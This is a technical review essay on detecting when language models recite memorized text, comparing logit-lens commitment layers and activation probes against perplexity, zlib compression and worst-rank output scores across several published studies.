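A model can give two tokens the same final probability even though one ranked first through most of the layers and the other only near the end. Perplexity and entropy use only the final probabilities, so they miss this difference. If memorized tokens tended to become top-ranked at different layers from other tokens, a detector could use that timing as additional evidence.

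### Reading a layer as a prediction

Researchers measure this timing with the logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It puts the hidden state of any layer ℓ through the model's final output step, which is possible because hidden states have the same number of entries at every layer:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

The logit-lens distribution at layer ℓ is the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. At the last layer, L, it is the model's real output. A token's rank at layer ℓ is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability there, so the top token has rank 1.

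Let v* be the token that ends on top. The commitment layer is the earliest layer from which v* stays there:

$$c = \min\{\,\ell : \mathrm{rank}^{(k)}(v^*) = 1 \ \text{ for every } k = \ell,\dots,L\,\}$$

The condition covers every later layer because a token can rank first at one layer and lose that rank at a later one. If a token ranks first at layer 3, drops to second at layer 6, and ranks first again from layer 9 onward, its commitment layer is 9.

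The following invented figures trace two tokens through a model with 12 layers.

| Layer | Token A: rank | Token A: probability | Token B: rank | Token B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | under 0.001 | 1,500 | under 0.001 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.06 | 700 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 410 | under 0.001 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |

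The two tokens each add −ln 0.97, or 0.030, to the log-loss, so they affect perplexity equally. Their entropies are also equal if the model spreads the remaining 0.03 over other tokens in the same way. The tokens then differ only in their commitment layers, which are 5 and 10.

Logit-lens timing can add to output probability as a signal only if memorized tokens become top-ranked at different layers from other tokens with the same final probability. Memorized tokens usually have high final probabilities, and confident predictions may generally become top-ranked early, so the layer might only be a rough measure of the final probability, which the output already provides.

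### Idioms as memorized text

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) followed predictions through the layers of two GPT-2 models and two BERT models, which fill in a masked word. They chose idioms because they wanted prompts that a model could complete correctly only from memory. Taken literally, "crying over spilt" could end with any drink, but only "milk" completes the idiom.

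They required each idiom to have only one correct last word in any context, and required that predicting it take the whole prompt. They dropped idioms of fewer than four words, since "break a" could end in "promise" as easily as "leg". They also dropped an idiom if at least three of four language models could predict its last word from a fragment of the prompt, or if that word was close in meaning to a word in the prompt. They kept 814 idioms, including "make a mountain out of a molehill", and excluded others such as "boys will be boys".

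Haviv and her colleagues counted an idiom as memorized if the model predicted the first token of the idiom's last word. GPT-2 medium had memorized 364 idioms by this standard, and GPT-2 large had memorized 392. The researchers compared these with the idioms the model got wrong and with Wikipedia prompts of similar length. In all three groups, they tracked the token the model finally predicted, whether or not it was right.

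For memorized idioms, the final token's rank improved first and its probability rose later. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the token ranked near the top by about layer 20, while its probability was still below 0.1. The probability then rose sharply, and it ended above 0.6 on average in all four models. In both comparison groups, the two phases were less distinct and the final probability was about 0.2.

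In GPT-2 medium, the memorized tokens started with a worse average rank than the other predictions, about 6,000 against about 3,000. Haviv and colleagues suggest that early layers promote tokens that complete common word pairs, whereas the end of an idiom depends on the whole phrase. But a few very poor ranks can dominate such an average. When the researchers grouped the model's memorized idioms by how their tokens' ranks changed across layers, 55 percent fell into a group whose tokens started with good ranks.

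The researchers then tested GPT-2 medium on 100 memorized idioms while disabling parts of its feed-forward networks. Each feed-forward update is a weighted sum of 4,096 vectors. They set either the ten largest contributions or all the others to zero, in up to three consecutive layers. Zeroing all but the ten largest in the first layer changed every prediction. The effect shrank rapidly over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, the same treatment rarely changed the predicted token, although it reduced the token's probability by up to 33 percent.

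These results fit the idea that early layers select the memorized token and later layers raise its probability. But the experiment did not test ordinary predictions for comparison. Damaging an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so it might have disrupted ordinary predictions just as much.

### Ranks against final probability

An appendix to the idiom study comes closest to testing whether timing adds information beyond the output probabilities. Haviv and colleagues trained logistic-regression classifiers to separate memorized from non-memorized idioms, using balanced test sets on which guessing would be right half the time. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

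| What the classifier receives | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | BERT base | BERT large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens occur | 58.0 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
| Last-layer probability | 79.5 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 74.2 |
| Probabilities at all layers | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 77.6 |
| Ranks at all layers | 63.2 | 59.5 | 73.3 | 64.5 |
| Probabilities and ranks | 83.6 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| Final hidden state | 72.0 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 66.0 |

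Using the probabilities at all layers gave accuracy 0.7 to 6.5 points higher than using the last-layer probability alone. Since accuracy varied by about 2 to 5 points across random splits, the gain is plausible for GPT-2 medium and BERT base and negligible for GPT-2 large. Ranks, which determine the commitment layer, did far worse than the last-layer probability alone in three of the four models, and adding them to the probabilities slightly lowered accuracy in all four.

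This is weak evidence against the commitment layer, because the classifier received raw ranks. A linear classifier treats the difference between ranks 5,001 and 5,010 the same as the difference between ranks 1 and 10, although only the second matters much for the prediction. The commitment layer discards the large ranks, so it might have done better. The labels also favor the final probability, because a model that hasn't memorized an idiom will usually give no ending a high probability.

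A second experiment in the study gives better evidence for timing. It used factual statements such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", of which GPT-2 medium completed 786 correctly and 17,069 incorrectly. The correct completions went through the same two phases as the memorized idioms, but their final probability was only about 0.21, close to that of the Wikipedia prompts in the idiom experiment. The researchers attribute the low figure to prompts with several acceptable endings, having found more than one correct continuation among the top five tokens for 82 of 100 prompts. The path through the layers therefore differed from that of the Wikipedia prompts even though the average final probability was similar. However, this comparison uses group averages, and the predicted words were of different kinds, since a fact usually ends in a name while a random Wikipedia passage may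 continue with "the".

### Twenty models and a label that selects for confidence

Most evidence on longer passages comes from Chen, Han and Miyao's *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026). They studied 20 models from six families with known training data (Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and three generations of OLMo). They gave each model 32 tokens from a training text, had it generate the next 32 by greedy decoding, and counted how many matched the original at the same position. They called a sequence memorized if all 32 generated tokens matched and unmemorized if none did.

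Under the logit lens, the probability rose slowly through the early layers and then jumped in the later ones for both groups, so a late jump does not indicate memorization. The memorized tokens did have a higher probability in the later layers, by a margin the researchers describe as often above 0.5, and they became highly predictable well before the last layer.

Chen, Han and Miyao propose that early layers prepare a recitation and later layers convert it into high probabilities, much as the idiom study suggests. When they added random noise to the first layer's output, later layers partly restored the normal internal state, but less completely for memorized sequences. They take this as a sign that recitation depends on particular components.

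Much of the probability gap follows from how the sequences are labeled. Suppose a model's top token is correct about as often as its probability implies. If that probability is 0.97 at every step, the model gets all 32 tokens right about 38 percent of the time. At 0.9 it does so 3 percent of the time, and at 0.5 about two times in ten billion. Choosing sequences where all 32 tokens match therefore selects for high final-layer probabilities, and choosing sequences with no matches tends to select for low ones. A group with high probabilities at the last layer will probably also have higher probabilities a few layers earlier, whatever the cause of the model's confidence.

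The study also doesn't specify whether the curves for unmemorized sequences show the probability of the token the model generated or of the token in the training text. If they show the generated token, the comparison is between confident and less confident predictions. If they show the training-text token, its probability had to end below 0.5, because the model ranked another token above it when generating. Such a token has no commitment layer, because it never finishes top-ranked, and part of the gap would result from the choice of token alone.

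The two groups probably differ in content as well. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, about 75 percent of the memorized sequences came from sources the researchers class as structural, such as code, which were only five of the 17 sources they sampled. Unmemorized sequences also tended to contain rarer tokens. If the logit-lens curves are based on the same mix of texts, comparing them partly means comparing code with prose.

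### Leaked math answers in Qwen

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for timing effects of benchmark contamination in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model whose training data probably included the questions in the MATH-500 math test. Earlier researchers had trained the model further by reinforcement learning, and its MATH-500 score rose even though they rewarded it at random or for wrong answers. Yan and colleagues argue that this training made the model retrieve answers it had already memorized.

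The researchers treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. This label is noisy. In a later experiment, the original model correctly answered 78 percent of the MATH-500 questions labelled as leaked, though by definition it should have got them all wrong. Some questions also went from wrong to right on LiveMathBench, a newer test that the researchers regard as free of contamination.

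The logit-lens evidence consists of a few individual questions. For a question whose answer is 4, the researchers sampled two solutions from the tuned model, one correct and one ending in 3. In the correct solution, an early signal for "4" appeared at layer 19 of 28. The probability of "4" dipped at layers 21 and 22, then the feed-forward network at layer 23 raised it to the top rank, where it stayed. In the wrong solution, the networks at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the signal at layer 19 had been weaker and "3" ended up ranked first. Two other questions showed a pattern similar to the correct solution's.

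In the controls, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, the answer's probability was negligible until the last few layers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that these models had no memorized answer to retrieve. The contrast is suggestive, but the controls differ from Qwen in training and number of layers, and the logit lens may work less well on them. A control within Qwen would compare leaked questions with clean ones that it answers with equal confidence.

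One of the study's examples also shows that an answer from the contaminated set can appear late. On a question whose answer is 2, the tuned model failed until the researchers amplified certain neurons. It then answered correctly, but "2" appeared only in the final two layers, much as it did in Llama and OLMo.

The researchers have stronger evidence that the middle layers matter for the leaked questions. When they restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 percent, while accuracy on questions the model had always answered correctly barely changed. A linear probe separated the two groups of questions best at layer 20. However, the groups also differ in difficulty, and the researchers did not test whether an output score could separate them equally well.

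Perplexity, an output score, differed between whole tests. During training with false rewards, the perplexity of the correct answers fell on MATH-500 but stayed high on LiveMathBench. It rose instead in Llama and OLMo. The study therefore has no example of contamination that the logit lens detected and perplexity missed.

### Common words and unreliable early layers

The kind of word being predicted can also cause early commitment. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) traced predictions on Wikipedia text through four models. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. The pattern was similar for the last time a token moved into first place, which corresponds to the commitment layer.

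A difference in vocabulary could therefore be mistaken for memorization. Suppose function words become top-ranked at layer 5 and content words at layer 20. The average layer would be 11 for a text with 60 percent function words and 14 for one with 40 percent. A detector that treats early top ranking as evidence of memorization would flag the first text even if the model had seen neither.

A token's position in a phrase has a similar effect. When Pythia-6.9B correctly completed a fact with a three-token answer, the first token became top-ranked at around layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12. Once the model has written "New York", it needs little computation to predict "City". Most tokens in a long recitation are continuations like this, so they may become top-ranked early, as may the tokens of any familiar phrase in a new text.

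Gupta and colleagues didn't use the logit lens for these measurements because it gives poor readings of early layers. The output matrix is fitted to the last layer's hidden states, and earlier layers may represent the same information in different directions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens produced no plausible early predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, its predictions made no sense before layer 21. If that were typical, the logit lens couldn't give any token in that model a meaningful commitment layer below 21.

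The tuned lens partly corrects this by translating each layer's hidden state before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

Researchers train a separate matrix A_ℓ and vector b_ℓ for each layer to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. These predictions have much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens and resemble the final distribution more closely. But because the matrix and vector are trained to match the final output, they may rank a token first at an earlier layer than the model's own output matrix would.

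How often common tokens rank first in early layers depends on the lens. With the tuned lens, the ten most frequent tokens make up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at Pythia-6.9B's first layer and about a third at the last layer. Later layers replace roughly 80 percent of these early predictions. With the logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers are not among the thousand most frequent, which the researchers attribute to bad decoding.

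They also checked whether the tuned lens creates the bias toward common words. They trained a version in which the word "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This suggests that the preference for common words comes from the model. A study of commitment layers should therefore control for frequency and repeat its measurements with both lenses.

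Token frequency is a less convincing explanation for the idiom results than for the 20-model study, whose memorized sequences contained more common tokens. Idioms tend to end in content words such as "milk", which should become top-ranked late, and the correlation between a predicted token's frequency and its initial rank was weak in both GPT-2 models (−0.22 and −0.18).

Early agreement with the final output also appears in research that isn't about memorization. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) studied models that describe images and measured how much probability each layer gives to the tokens that rank highest in the final layer. Tokens that described the image truthfully gained this probability in earlier layers than invented ones did. Early agreement may therefore mean that a prediction has strong support, whether from the prompt, an image or a memorized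 text.

### The test that is missing

A literature search found no study that compares the commitment layer with perplexity or entropy at equal final probability. Related work uses similar measurements for other purposes. *TriLens* (2026) uses the entropy at each layer to detect hallucinations, and the most useful layer ranged from 4 to 31 depending on the model and data set. *LLM Microscope* (2025) records each token's rank and entropy at every layer, under both lenses, to predict whether an answer is correct. *LogitTrace* (2025) compares layer-by-layer signals with perplexity for detecting benchmark contamination, but it uses the whole path of the logits across layers rather than the commitment layer alone.

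A direct test would use a model whose training data are public. The researcher would pair each token from passages the model recites with a token from passages it never saw, choosing pairs with nearly the same final probability and entropy and matching frequency, part of speech and position. Perplexity and entropy could then do no better than chance at identifying the recited token in each pair. If the commitment layer, where the final token first becomes top-ranked, did better than chance, it would provide new information.

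Suppose the researcher has 400 such pairs. The recited token becomes top-ranked at an earlier layer in 240 pairs, the unseen token does in 120, and the two tie in 40. Counting a tie as half a success, the commitment layer picks out the recited token in 260 of 400 pairs, or 65 percent. If these pairs were matched only on final probability, and also matching them on word frequency lowered the figure to 52 percent, differences in word frequency would explain nearly all of the effect.

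Matching discards many tokens, and a regression can use all of them:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{recited})}{P(\text{unseen})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p + \beta_2 H + \beta_3 \ln f + \beta_4\,\frac{c}{L}$$

Here p is the final probability, H is the output entropy, f is the token's frequency, and c/L is the commitment layer as a share of the model's depth. The researcher would fit the equation with and without the last term and compare the results under the usual controls of a matched evaluation, including a similar model that was not trained on the recited passages.

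The test should allow for memorized tokens becoming top-ranked either earlier or later than other tokens. In ordinary text, tokens with a final probability of 0.97 are mostly easy ones, such as function words and the ends of familiar phrases, which become top-ranked in early layers. When a model recites a memorized passage, it can also assign 0.97 to a surname or telephone number that depends on the whole context. If the pairs are matched only on final probability, the memorized token may well be the one that becomes top-ranked later, at layer 10.

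## Detecting verbatim recitation: activation probes against perplexity and zlib

A test of the commitment layer needs passages that a model recites, and anyone who has the passages can find these without a detector, by comparing the output of greedy decoding with the original. This comparison is the definition of the label, so no detector can be more accurate. It doesn't even require the model to generate anything. Greedy decoding reproduces a continuation exactly when every true token ranks first after the true tokens before it, so one pass over the text is enough:

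$$x \text{ is recited} \iff \max_{i>k}\ \mathrm{rank}_i(x_i) = 1$$

Here the first k tokens are the prompt, and rank_i(x_i) is the rank of the true token in the model's final distribution at position i. The worst rank in the continuation is an output score with an AUC of 1.0 on this label. Perplexity uses the same distributions but averages over the tokens, so it can misclassify text that the worst rank classifies correctly.

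Internal states can therefore help only when the task is different. A company that screens a chatbot's replies may not have the text they were copied from, or may want a warning before the model has written anything. An investigator may need to tell a recited passage from one that any good model could predict, such as a list of numbers in order. Output scores are still available in all of these cases, because a model assigns probabilities to its own words whether or not anyone has the original. A probe is therefore worth using only if it detects recitation better than those scores do.

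### How two probe studies chose their texts

*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (Slonski, 2024) reports up to 99.9 percent accuracy in detecting memorized text from the activations of Pythia 1B. Slonski manually tested the model on texts that people often copy, such as speeches, Bible passages, nursery rhymes and licences, and kept 100 for which it predicted the correct words with very high confidence. Slonski paired each with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorized, such as an obscure speech for a famous one. Labeling these texts by hand produced 10,000 tokens, half of them memorized.

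Slonski then ranked the model's activations by how well each separated the two groups of tokens, using a measure called Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}$$

M₁ and M₂ are the activation's average values on memorized and unmemorized tokens, and SD_pooled is its typical spread within a group. If a neuron averages −4 on memorized tokens and 0 on the others, with a spread of 1 in each group, d is −4. If both distributions are bell-shaped, a threshold at −2 would classify about 98 percent of the tokens correctly. The activations that best separated the two groups were inside the feed-forward networks, and a single neuron in layer 10 classified 99 percent of the tokens correctly. Picking the best of many thousands of neurons inflates the measured accuracy, but chance alone would not bring it close to 99 percent.

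The 99.9 percent figure is how often Slonski's probes matched labels that came from one layer-10 neuron. In a large sample of web text, a run of at least ten tokens counted as memorized if the neuron's activation stayed on the memorized side of a threshold throughout, and as unmemorized if it stayed on the other side. Slonski set aside runs on the memorized side with a mean log-loss above 2, and trained the probes on a million tokens of each kind. The figure mainly shows that a probe can predict what one neuron does, which is easy for a probe that reads later layers.

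Slonski also points out that the memorized runs came from particular kinds of text while the others came from anywhere, so the probes could have learned to distinguish kinds of text rather than memorization. Accuracy stayed near 100 percent on a curated set where both groups came from the same kinds of text. That is better evidence, although Slonski doesn't say that these texts were separate from the ones used to find the neuron.

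Slonski did not test perplexity or entropy on the same tokens. Both measures would probably have done very well, because the memorized texts were chosen for the model's confidence in them. At the start of the memorized speeches, the mean log-loss was 0.15 (a perplexity of 1.16). For reworded versions of unmemorized speeches, it was 1.7 (a perplexity of 5.5), even with five similar versions earlier in the prompt. A probe could also use information about the model's confidence in the hidden state, since one entry of that vector correlated at about −0.7 with the probability of the top token.

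Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested their probe on texts left out of its training, which is a harder task. They wanted to know whether methods for making a model forget a text actually remove it. For the six-layer Pythia-70M, they used eight short texts: four software licences, two pieces of standard Python code, a Creative Commons notice and the "Lorem ipsum" placeholder. Each had a paraphrase in the same style. For example, the MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and its paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions".

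They put each of 24 neutral openings in front of every text and recorded the hidden state of the last token. They then trained a linear probe on seven of the eight pairs and tested it on the other, repeating this until every pair had been tested. As a control, they used the probe to separate the paraphrases from a second set of paraphrases. The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out texts.

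| Depth | Memorized text or paraphrase | First or second paraphrase | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.471 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.568 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.503 | 0.477 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.494 | 0.526 |
| 5 | 0.891 | 0.488 | 0.474 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 0.455 | 0.549 |

An accuracy of 0.992 on unfamiliar texts is impressive, but it comes from only eight pairs. The 24 versions of a text differ only in their openings, so they are not 24 independent tests.

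Rupa and Andy did not compare the probe with an output score, but the way they selected the texts determines how perplexity would perform. They required memorized texts to have a mean log-probability above −2 per token, and the lowest was −1.987, for the BSD licence. Seven of the eight paraphrases were below −3, and the other was at −2.675. A threshold of −2.3 would classify all 16 texts correctly, so perplexity has an accuracy of 1.000 on the screened texts. The −2 cutoff is also a loose test of memorization. The BSD licence's score corresponds to a perplexity of 7.3, and a model with that perplexity on a licence may well fail to recite it.

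They also built a larger set from the Pile, on which Pythia was trained. They scored 4,000 documents by the share of continuation tokens that the model ranked first, took the top 30 as memorized and drew the controls from the bottom. The model got 98 percent of the tokens right in the memorized group and 35 percent in the controls. At depth 3, the probe's accuracy was 0.965. All of these documents were training data, so the probe could not have succeeded by distinguishing training data from unseen text. But the labels again came from an output score, which therefore separates the groups perfectly. The set is also narrow, since 28 of the 30 memorized documents came from GitHub.

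Neither study could have found an advantage over output scores, because both used those scores to choose their texts. Haviv and colleagues' idiom experiment did test both kinds of signal against the same labels. The last-layer probability outperformed the final hidden state in all four models, but those labels also favored the probability. A fair test would use recited and unrecited texts with similar perplexity.

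### What the probes respond to

The probes may still detect something that perplexity misses, but it may be genre rather than memorization. In GPT-2 Medium, four of Rupa and Andy's seven memorized texts were legal. They applied their probes to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. The probe on the embeddings, which precede the first layer, classified 93.9 percent of them as memorized, so it had mostly learned to recognize legal language. The probe at depth 21 classified only 14.9 percent as memorized. It clearly depends less on genre, but that false alarm rate is still too high for most uses.

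The depth-21 probe also classified the code paraphrases as memorized. Rupa and Andy count this as a success because several of the snippets had log-probabilities between −1.12 and −1.41, above the −1.5 they required of memorized text in this model. If those snippets were in fact memorized and mislabeled, perplexity identified them too, without training. The explanation covers only some of the snippets.

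A more serious problem appeared when Rupa and Andy ran the procedure on a randomly initialized Pythia-70M, which had memorized nothing. They measured how much the probe's accuracy on memorized texts exceeded its accuracy in the control, which used two sets of paraphrases. On a set of seven texts, this gap averaged 0.188 across the layers of the untrained network and 0.323 across those of the trained one. The untrained network therefore produced nearly three fifths of the trained network's average gap.

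An untrained network still produces different vectors for different words, so the probe may have found a difference in wording between the originals and the paraphrases. The published examples suggest one such difference, since both paraphrases of the MIT licence turn a grant of permission into a refusal. If other licences were reworded in the same way, a probe could learn the pattern from some and apply it to the rest. Comparing two sets of paraphrases would not reveal this, because both sets would contain the refusals.

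The untrained network's gap was largest in the first layer, at 0.327, and vanished by the last. The trained network's gap peaked at 0.643 at depth 4 and was still 0.241 at depth 6. This difference makes the probe's results in the deeper layers more credible. But when Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized and control continuations with the same prefix and similar vocabulary, held-out accuracy ranged from 0.590 to 0.727, far below the 0.992 on the original texts. Much of the probe's success on those texts probably came from their wording.

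Slonski's probes also reacted to genre in early layers. Putting "Here is a passage from the Bible" before an unmemorized speech raised the probe's score from 54 to 86 out of 100 at the first layer, but only from 0 to 2 at the last. When five memorized speeches came before an unmemorized one, the score over the unmemorized speech's first 20 usable tokens was still 25 at the last layer, even though the model's predictions had hardly changed. Perplexity would have been more reliable in that case.

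The probe does better on repeated text. If a paragraph appears twice in a prompt, the model can predict the second copy almost perfectly by copying the first, so the second copy has very low perplexity whether or not the model memorized the paragraph. To exclude this kind of confidence, Slonski counted repetitions, retrieved facts and completed patterns as unmemorized when choosing the neuron that labeled the web text. The resulting probe gave memorized speeches an average score of 98.6 at the last layer. With five exact copies earlier in the prompt, the score fell to 40.8, while a second probe, trained to detect repetition, gave 100.

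Perplexity alone cannot distinguish memorized text from text copied from the prompt. Searching the prompt for the same words can, at least for exact copies. Slonski argues that the repetition probe also recognizes looser copies, such as a blog post's title reappearing in its web address. A fair comparison would add a text search to the output classifier, since the search takes little compute and doesn't use the model.

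Rupa and Andy found the opposite case, where the probe misses text that perplexity easily catches. They fine-tuned Pythia-70M on an invented string until its log-probability was −0.007 per token, a perplexity of 1.007. A probe trained on the naturally memorized texts scored 0.500 on the string at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. What the probe had learned from licences and boilerplate memorized in the model's original training didn't carry over to a string learned quickly in fine-tuning.

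The two studies also disagree about whether recitation depends on what the probes detect. Slonski weakened the activations along the probe's direction at many layers, searching for strengths that would make memorized text as hard to predict as other text. This succeeded, with almost no effect on unmemorized text. Rupa and Andy removed their probe's direction at one layer. The gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the log-probability of the memorized texts fell by at most 0.116 per token, and the model kept reciting them. Part of the signal returned in later layers. The results may differ because Slonski intervened at many layers and chose the strengths to produce the desired outcome.

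A signal that is separate from recitation could still help show whether a model retains traces of text it has stopped reciting. Rupa and Andy trained a very small model to memorize nine strings, then trained it to imitate a model that had never memorized them. The probability of the strings fell below 0.00003, yet the probe still separated their openings from control openings with an accuracy of 0.922, compared with 0.661 at the best layer of the model that had never memorized them. These detections are false alarms if the label is recitation, but they show that the hidden states contain information that prompting does not reveal. Rupa and Andy did not check whether a classifier trained on output scores could find the same traces.

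### Where an average over tokens misleads

Output scores also fail in some cases. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pythia models using a public list of every text in the Pile that each model recites. A model recites a text if, given the first 32 tokens, it produces the next 32 exactly. For the 12-billion-parameter model, they compared the perplexity of recited and unrecited texts by number of copies in the Pile. The two groups had clearly different perplexities when texts had few copies, with the largest difference at six. For heavily duplicated texts, the perplexities were almost identical and no longer predicted which texts the model would recite.

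The likely reason is that the model assigns high probability to most heavily duplicated texts, including many that it fails to recite perfectly. Suppose a model gives all 32 tokens of a common licence a probability of 0.97. It recites the licence with a perplexity of 1.03. In a slightly different version, one token has a probability of 0.3 because a more common word has 0.6. The model gets that word wrong, so the text counts as unrecited, but its perplexity is only 1.07. The model may also recite a rare text in which every token has a probability of 0.8, giving a perplexity of 1.25. No perplexity threshold can separate the two recited texts from the near miss, because its perplexity falls between theirs.

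The worst rank separates them easily, so the output probabilities still contain the information, and perplexity fails because it averages over tokens. Perplexity's weakness on duplicated text is therefore not evidence that hidden states would do better.

Averaging can also hide a text that is memorized except for a few words. Slonski examined 1,000 sequences that the probe classified as memorized despite a mean log-loss above 2. In 79 percent of them, a few tokens with very high losses had pulled up the average. Many were website templates with a different name or specification filled in each time. In a 20-token notice, for example, 16 fixed tokens might have a loss of 0.05 each and the four tokens of a company's name a loss of 11 each. The mean would be 2.24 and the median 0.05, so a detector based on the median would find a template that one based on the mean would miss.

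Another 18 percent of the sequences were short phrases such as "Click here to" and standard disclaimers, which Slonski did not consider truly memorized. To reduce such errors, Slonski trained a new probe on labels that depended on the token's loss ℓ:

$$\text{label} = \Big(1 - \frac{\min(\ell, 2)}{2}\Big)^2$$

A memorized token with a loss of 0 gets a label of 1, one with a loss of 1 gets 0.25, and one with a loss of 2 or more gets 0. Unmemorized tokens get 0 whatever their loss. With the new probe, the average score on the misclassified tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average on correctly identified tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. The improvement came from including loss in the labels, and a classifier could have used loss directly.

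Averaging over a whole text also loses the contrast between a prompt and its continuation. Prashanth and colleagues trained logistic regressions to predict which texts a model recites, using perplexity, token frequencies, duplicate counts and other features. A predictable continuation made recitation more likely for every kind of text. An unpredictable prompt did too, except for texts that follow a simple template, such as counting upward. They suggest that an unusual prompt often has only one continuation in the training data, so it identifies the text to recall. (Their introduction describes the opposite pattern for heavily duplicated text, so the finding is safer for rare text.)

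A passage might have a perplexity of 40 on its first 32 tokens and 1.05 on the next 32. Its overall perplexity is about 6.5, the same as an ordinary passage with 6.5 throughout. Reporting the two halves separately would make the recited passage stand out. The prompt's perplexity is also available before the model generates any text, so it could contribute to an early warning. The accuracy figures for the activation probes don't measure early warning, because those probes classify text the model has already read.

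### An easy forecast from perplexity and zlib

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, predicted before training a model what it would recite. In knowledge distillation, a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million web texts and used it to teach a 1.4-billion-parameter one on the same texts. The student recited 706 of them, meaning it produced 50 tokens exactly from a 50-token prompt.

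They then trained a logistic regression to separate these 706 texts from others, using only the teacher's perplexity and the size of the text after zlib compression. Its AUC was 0.9998. It found every recited text in the test sets, and 99.4 percent of the texts it flagged were in fact recited.

This task is much easier than the figure suggests. The recited texts were unusually repetitive or formulaic, and the researchers compared them with texts drawn at random from the rest of the million. Few random web pages compress as well as a list or a template, so the test included few texts that were compressible but not recited. In a related classifier with four features, the weight was −4.50 for compressed size and −0.33 and −0.40 for the two perplexities. Compressed size depends on the text alone, so this classifier relied mostly on a blind baseline.

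Recited texts also made up one in four of the test texts, compared with about one in 1,400 in the full collection. A precision of 99.4 percent on the test sets means that the classifier flags about 0.2 percent of unrecited texts. Among a million texts, it would raise roughly 2,000 false alarms alongside the 706 correct detections, so only about a quarter of the flagged texts would be recited.

Borkar and colleagues also report a harder comparison, in which both groups of texts were easily memorized. They trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model on the texts without a teacher, and it recited many more of them than the student did. They then tried to separate the texts that the student recited from those that only this other model recited. The AUC was 0.745 using the teacher's perplexity and 0.754 using the perplexity of the model trained without a teacher. It reached 0.855 using the difference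 between the teacher's and student's predictions, but that requires a trained student, so it can't predict recitation before the student is trained. The researchers did not try the teacher's hidden states, an obvious candidate for this comparison.

Their experiments with other model families show more clearly what perplexity adds to zlib. They trained Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 models on the same texts and found no overlap between families in what the models recited. Measures of how well the texts compress were highly correlated across the families (0.95 to 0.99), so compression can identify text that is easy to memorize but not which model memorized it. Perplexity could identify the model, because texts that one model recited had low perplexity under that model and high perplexity under the others. A blind baseline could not have produced this result, since the same texts served as positives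 for one model and negatives for another.

### Recited text that the model never saw

An exact match shows that a model can produce a text, but not always where the text came from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters that they trained from scratch. They collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model produced exactly when given the first half, about 152,000 of them for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. They then deleted these sequences from the training data, trained a new model on the rest, and tested it on the deleted sequences.

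When the researchers removed only exact copies, the new models still completed up to 40 percent of the sequences. When they removed every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the models completed about 1 percent. The researchers searched the original data for some of the sequences that the models still completed and found near-duplicates for every one. Under the stricter filter, the completed sequences were increasingly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

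Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could produce this effect deliberately. They took recent texts that the models were very unlikely to have seen and fine-tuned the models on damaged copies, for example with many tokens replaced at random. No copy contained a long run of the original. Even with half the tokens replaced in each copy, a model with only half a billion parameters learned to complete one text word for word.

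If a model recites a text that has no exact match in its training data, a detector that flags the text is right when the label is recitation and wrong when the label is membership. This distinction matters most for probes, which are supposed to reveal more than whether the model produces the words. A probe that responds equally to a memorized letter and to Roman numerals provides no more information than comparing the model's output with the text.

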